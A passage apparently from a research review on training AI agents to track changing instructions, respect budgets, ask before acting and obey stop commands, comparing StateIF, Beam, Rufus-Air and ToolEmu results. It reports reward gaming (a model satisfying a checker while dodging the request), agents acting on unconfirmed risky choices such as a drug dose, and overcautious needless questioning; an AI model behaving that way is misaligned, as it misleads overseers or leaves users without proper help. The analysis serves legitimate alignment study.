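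To build better training data, the researchers had a larger model rewrite existing instructions. For each one, the model could split the task into two steps, add a task before or after it, or leave it unchanged. For example, "How did Julius Caesar die?" became a request to answer that question and then explain the consequences. The larger model also wrote a reply to each new chain of tasks. By the second round it left most instructions unchanged, so the researchers stopped there.

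After this sequential instruction tuning, Llama-3-8B both repeated and answered the question in 95% of cases. In a test that asked models to translate a passage into English and then answer a question about it, the share of replies that attempted every step rose from 5.4% to 75.7%, and accuracy rose from 38.5% to 44.7%. The training data for that test contained the same translation instruction, so the increase in replies attempting every step is partly due to practice on a familiar prompt.

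Chaining tasks in the training data itself seems to matter. On a test of chained tasks, the tuned model beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 50.3% of comparisons. Splitting the training chains into separate examples lowered this to 11.9%, and presenting them as dialogue turns lowered it to 30.5%. But the test puts all the tasks in a chain into one prompt, which favours training data in the same form.

In every training example, the model completes the whole chain in a single reply. Hu and colleagues point out that their instructions need no user input between steps. This makes the method convenient, but it means that no example has the model do the first step, end its turn and wait for the user to respond.

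### StateIF: a record for every instruction

StateIF, the method from *When Instructions Change*, trains a model on rules that change during a conversation. It represents each instruction as a record with eight fields: an identifier, the wording, who gave it, the turn it first appeared in, its scope, its current status, the instruction that last changed its status, and any condition that triggers it. Seven kinds of action can affect the status.

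| Action | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Present results as a table" | The rule becomes active |
| Override | "Reply in English from now on", after a request for Chinese | The old rule is superseded |
| Revoke | "Forget the table" | The rule is revoked |
| Except | "Skip the table this once" | The rule is superseded for one turn, then active again; the exception expires |
| Conditional | "Add a risk note whenever a price comes up" | The rule is dormant, and active only while its condition holds |
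| Reaffirm | "Keep using tables" | None |
| Expire | The three turns for which a rule applied are over | The rule is expired |

The sixth status, conflict, marks an instruction overridden by one from a higher-ranked source, such as a user's request for internal prices when the system message forbids revealing them. The reply should satisfy every active instruction and show no trace of those that are superseded, revoked or expired. Instructions marked dormant or conflict don't affect the score directly.

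The conditional rule about risk notes comes from the paper, where the user gives it in turn 2 and revokes it in turn 5. The table adds some ordinary questions around it.

| Turn | The user's message | Status of the rule | What the reply should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Add a risk note whenever a price comes up" | Dormant | Acknowledge the rule |
| 3 | "What does the basic plan cost?" | Active | Give the price and a risk note |
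| 4 | "Which languages does it support?" | Dormant | Answer without a note |
| 5 | "You can drop the risk notes" | Revoked | Acknowledge the change |
| 6 | "And the premium plan?" | Revoked | Give the price without a note |

The reward would penalize the model for following a revoked rule if it added a risk note in turn 6. Adding one in turn 4 is also a mistake, a false trigger, but it carries no penalty because the rule is dormant then. A separate part of the reward checks whether the model has written down the right status, but a model could write that the rule is dormant, add the note anyway and lose no points.

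### How StateIF generates and scores its data

Three language models produce the training conversations. One plays the user and chooses among 12 kinds of change or conflict. In 60% of cases it also makes its message harder to interpret, for example by burying a rule in other text or nesting negatives. The second keeps the records and rechecks them at every turn. The third plays the assistant and gets a hint that explains in plain sentences which rules apply and why. In an earlier version the hint was a table of statuses, and the assistant copied a status word from it in 35.4% of its reasoning, which a model without the table couldn't have done.

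Each conversation lasts 30 turns, and every turn becomes a separate example. The assistant writes five candidate replies per turn, and each gets the score

score = s − 0.2 × (lapsed rules still followed ÷ lapsed rules counted)

where s is the average score on the active constraints, and lapsed rules are those that are superseded, revoked or expired. StateIF keeps the best candidate if it scores above 0.95. This threshold is less strict than it looks. A reply that satisfies every active constraint but follows one of five lapsed rules scores 0.96, so it can enter the training data as a good example.

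Like StateWise, StateIF doesn't count lapsed rules that a reply could easily satisfy by chance. It leaves out all rules that only forbid something, which make up 37.8% of the lapsed rules, and doesn't penalize a reply that satisfies both the old and the new version of a rule. The penalty would therefore miss, for example, an agent that still refuses to delete anything after the user lifts a ban on deletion.

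Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning on 12,900 of these turns teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a list of instructions and their statuses. The model doesn't see its earlier lists, so it has to rebuild the list from the conversation each time. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_answer + R_state + R_repetition + R_invention

R_answer has the same form as the score but gives more weight to rules that the latest message changed. R_state compares the model's list with the correct one and counts both missing and wrong entries, so the model gains nothing by listing every rule it can find. The last two terms penalize repetitive reasoning and instructions or changes that the model made up. The researchers keep the three terms about reasoning smaller than R_answer so that a good list can't make up for a bad reply.

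### What StateIF improved

Across nine measures from five public benchmarks, the average gain was 6.4 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.3 for Qwen3-8B and 12.7 for Qwen3-32B. The table shows four of these measures, in percent, before and after training.

| Measure | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEQUOR, turns with every constraint satisfied | 51.3 → 57.4 | 62.6 → 71.1 | 55.8 → 77.3 |
| SysBench, unbroken run of correct turns from the start | 35.2 → 45.3 | 42.0 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 75.3 |
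| MultiChallenge, multi-turn conversations | 33.0 → 37.2 | 37.0 → 43.1 | 44.2 → 50.9 |
| ComplexBench, single prompts | 77.0 → 80.4 | 81.4 → 84.1 | 82.0 → 87.1 |

The 32B model gained an average of 14.7 points on multi-turn measures and 8.6 on single prompts. The smallest model, at 4B, gained almost equally on both, so it mostly got better at following instructions in general.

The clearest improvement was in persistence. Over 30 turns of SEQUOR, the untrained models' success rate per turn fell by 17.5, 15.9 and 32.5 points, in order of model size. After training, it fell by 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0 points. The paper attributes this to better handling of a changing set of rules, but the figures come from SEQUOR's Tuples regime, in which the constraints never change.

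The evidence that StateIF teaches models to drop cancelled rules is weaker. The StateIF paper gives no relapse rate before or after training, and StateWise found that some training for persistence makes relapse worse. The StateIF paper also doesn't test the written list, the penalty and the reinforcement learning separately, so it is unclear which produced the gains. With ImpRIF, a method that trains on single complex instructions, the same 32B model scored 57.8% on MultiChallenge, 6.9 points above StateIF. None of MultiChallenge's four categories involves withdrawing a constraint, so a model can score well without tracking which constraints have been withdrawn.

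### Two full training recipes

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agent work. For constraints in a single prompt, a reply earns a reward only if it passes both a Python checker and a judge. With the checker alone, the model learned to satisfy the constraint while avoiding the user's request. Reflection puts 70% of these constraints in the developer message and the rest in the user message, so that the model practises following constraints from both.

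Beam's multi-turn training targets four behaviours: continuing to follow a standing instruction, applying a conditional instruction only when its condition is met, combining a rule for the whole conversation with a rule for one turn, and replacing an earlier instruction with a later one. A judge alone scores the reply, using the constraints active on the final turn. It gives 1 if the reply satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise.

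This reward can catch a reply that follows a replaced instruction if the new version contradicts the old one, because the reply then breaks the new rule. It would miss a reply that follows a rule the user cancelled without replacing, since the judge gets no list of rules that no longer apply. A reply that still began with the date would get full marks, like the third attempt in the "Whole trace" column of the first table.

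Reflection reports that its score on IFBench, a single-prompt test, rose 24.7% during reinforcement learning. It attributes the gain to the single-turn training and gives no separate figure for the four multi-turn behaviours.

Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage trains on adversarial conversations. A language model plays a user who tries to make the assistant fail by piling up instructions, revising earlier ones and adding distractions. Several open models take turns as the assistant so that the data doesn't reflect one model's style. The 13,000 conversations average 6.1 turns. Chang and colleagues drop a conversation if a stronger model fails it four times or if the model in training already passes it more than 80% of the time. The reward is all-or-nothing and covers only the final reply. Programs check what they can, and a judge decides the rest.

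| Benchmark | Before this stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |

The 24.7-point gain on MultiChallenge is large, and scores on science questions and competition maths hardly changed. But the stage also trained on 14,000 single prompts with several constraints each. The result shows that models can improve a lot at multi-turn instructions without keeping a written list of statuses. Chang and colleagues don't measure revised instructions separately, so their results don't show how often models still follow a rule the user has replaced.

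When the researchers also scored optional content in the reward, with about ten requirements per conversation, the model began writing long replies to try to cover everything. Scoring only required content made the replies shorter.

Both recipes give the model a stored conversation and score its next reply. This is efficient, but the model never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, and the data include no tool calls made too soon.

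### Learning to ask before acting

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) scored whole traces, so early actions counted toward the score. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. A judge scores each trace from 0 to 3 for safety, giving the lowest score to agents that take risky actions without asking the user and are likely to cause severe harm. Helpfulness has a separate score. Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of traces whose scores differed by at least 2.

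In one task, a user asks for "a larger dosage" of a patient's diabetes drug without naming the dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B picked 1,500 mg and updated the record. Afterward, it asked the user to confirm the drug and the new dose.

Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. Across all the training runs, a linear fit between the two changes explained 77% of the variation. Training on both scores at once only produced another point on that line, even though the data included traces that scored well on both.

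The test probably causes some of this trade-off. An agent in ToolEmu asks its question in a final answer, which ends the task, so it never gets the reply it needs to finish. Asking about the dose scored 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness. With a simulated user to answer, the agent could have asked and then completed the task.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because it can strengthen waiting only if the model sometimes waits. Reflection models how common a behaviour becomes during training as

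dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds (the logarithm of π ÷ (1 − π)), g measures how much better it scores than the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the speed of learning. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts therefore changes about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. Beam rarely declined to answer factual questions it didn't know, so Reflection first fine-tuned it on examples that were two-thirds refusals to guess. An agent that almost never pauses would probably need examples of pausing first.

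The reward for those factual questions was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A similar reward could teach an agent when to ask. If acting correctly earns 1, asking earns a and acting wrongly costs c, acting pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

With a = 0.5 and c = 4, the agent should act alone only if it is more than 90% sure. This threshold works when the agent has to infer approval, but not when the user has given an explicit instruction such as "don't delete anything until I tell you to". Such an instruction applies however sure the agent is that the user will agree, so acting early should always score worse than waiting, even when the user would have approved.

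Training agents to ask questions can also make them ask too many. Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user held back information and the agent had to request it. Beam then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added one penalty for unnecessary follow-ups and another for asking instead of answering. Beam then asked fewer questions, but the lower number doesn't show whether it still asked the necessary ones.

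### Learning to keep to a budget

Among stopping conditions, stated budgets have the most detailed training results. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to work within limits on steps, tokens or app calls (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*). They varied the budget from task to task and told the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn.

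Agents that were told their budget often failed to finish within it. With 36 steps allowed, the untrained 9B model completed 37% of coding tasks within the limit and the 4B model completed 19%. Under token budgets, the 9B model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. Training on task success alone helped, but compliance with the budgets remained weak.

The researchers then compared ways to treat overspending. The table lists five of them and shows how far each method's rate of success within budget was, on average, below that of the best method at the same budget.

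| Reward | What happens when an attempt exceeds the budget | Average gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | A penalty for overspending that adapts to how often it happens, plus one for its size | 2.9 |
| Gate | The attempt continues but earns 0 | 3.3 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | The reward falls smoothly as overspending grows | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | The attempt continues but earns −1 | 6.0 |
| Trunc | The attempt ends at the limit | 7.6 |

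Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance, but its agents succeeded less often. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg makes agents hesitant near the limit, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose an agent can give up for a reward of 0, or continue with a 40% chance of finishing within the limit and a 60% chance of exceeding it. Under Gate, the expected reward for continuing is 0.4, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg, it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent should give up. The choice between the two depends on whether the user minds an overrun more than an unfinished task.

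Three of the budget-trained 9B agents also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The improvements carried over to budgets outside the training range and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. No method achieved perfect compliance in every setting.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines almost the same reward as Gate but rejects training on it directly as impractical, because agents have too many possible actions and the available tools and prices keep changing. Instead, it guides the choice of tools from outside the model. Lamb and colleagues' results weaken the objection about the number of actions, but they don't answer the one about changing tools and prices, because the team trained a separate agent for each environment and type of budget.

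A reward can also encourage an agent to leave part of its budget unused. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained search agents with a bonus that depends on

correct × (budget − searches used) / budget

With five searches allowed, this formula gives a bonus of 0.8 for a correct answer after one search and 0.2 after four. This could teach an agent to answer before it has enough evidence, so the researchers shrink the bonus on questions that the model often gets wrong. Keeping the bonus at full size lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 37.5% to 35.4%. Agents trained with budgets of up to five searches continued to improve when allowed six to eight. These experiments test how well agents use a search budget, not whether they stop at the limit on their own, since the setup allows no further searches once the budget runs out.

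### Waiting and stopping on command

None of these methods trains an agent to obey a typed "stop" or an explicit "don't act until I tell you to". Published examples of such training are hard to find, though developers may do it without describing it. Learning to respect a budget is only a partial substitute, because an agent can plan for a known limit but not for a stop command, which arrives without warning and may interrupt work that is going well.

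Graders can easily tell from the trace whether an agent obeyed an instruction to stop, as in Munirathinam's test. Choosing training tasks that don't reward a shortcut, such as always quitting early or never stopping, is harder. Developers would need to give equal weight to tasks with and without a stop instruction, and to place the stops at unpredictable points. They would also have to check whether the trained agent ends other jobs early, in the way that Beam carried its questions over into ordinary conversation.

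Training an agent to wait for approval also requires a user who replies. A stored conversation can show whether the agent ends its turn, but not whether it acts correctly on the reply. A simulated user would have to refuse some requests, approve others only in part and sometimes change the subject. If it always said yes, asking would make no difference to the outcome, and the agent could learn to treat asking as a formality. Ambiguous replies such as "looks good" are harder to use, because a judge could misread them and reward the wrong behavior.

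### Training compared with enforcement

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on halting AI agents, places the reliable stopping point in the program around the model. Whatever text the model produces, someone can revoke that program's credentials, close its account or cut its connection. Training does not guarantee that a model will follow instructions, and even after StateIF training, the 32B model broke at least one constraint in nearly a quarter of the SEQUOR turns tested.

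Later training can also alter behaviour that a model has already learned. In Plaut's experiments, training for safety and then for helpfulness preserved 84% of the gain in safety, while the reverse order preserved almost none of the gain in helpfulness. Chang and colleagues note that their order of stages doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters. Later training doesn't affect a block on deletion in the harness, because the block doesn't depend on those parameters.

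But a harness can't easily determine whether a message has cancelled the rule about risk notes, so that judgment still depends on training. Enforcing a step limit also doesn't help an agent finish its task. The untrained 9B model's 37% success rate counts only tasks completed within the limit, so a hard cut-off at 36 steps would leave the other 63% unfinished or wrong. Training helps the agent get more useful work done before the cut-off.

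It seems better to enforce the limit when the agent is in use than during training. Agents whose training runs ended at the limit did worse than agents that could continue past it without reward, probably because the second group could learn from what happened afterward. In a simulation, an overrun only uses extra computing time, so developers can allow it there and enforce the limit once the agent works on a user's real files.
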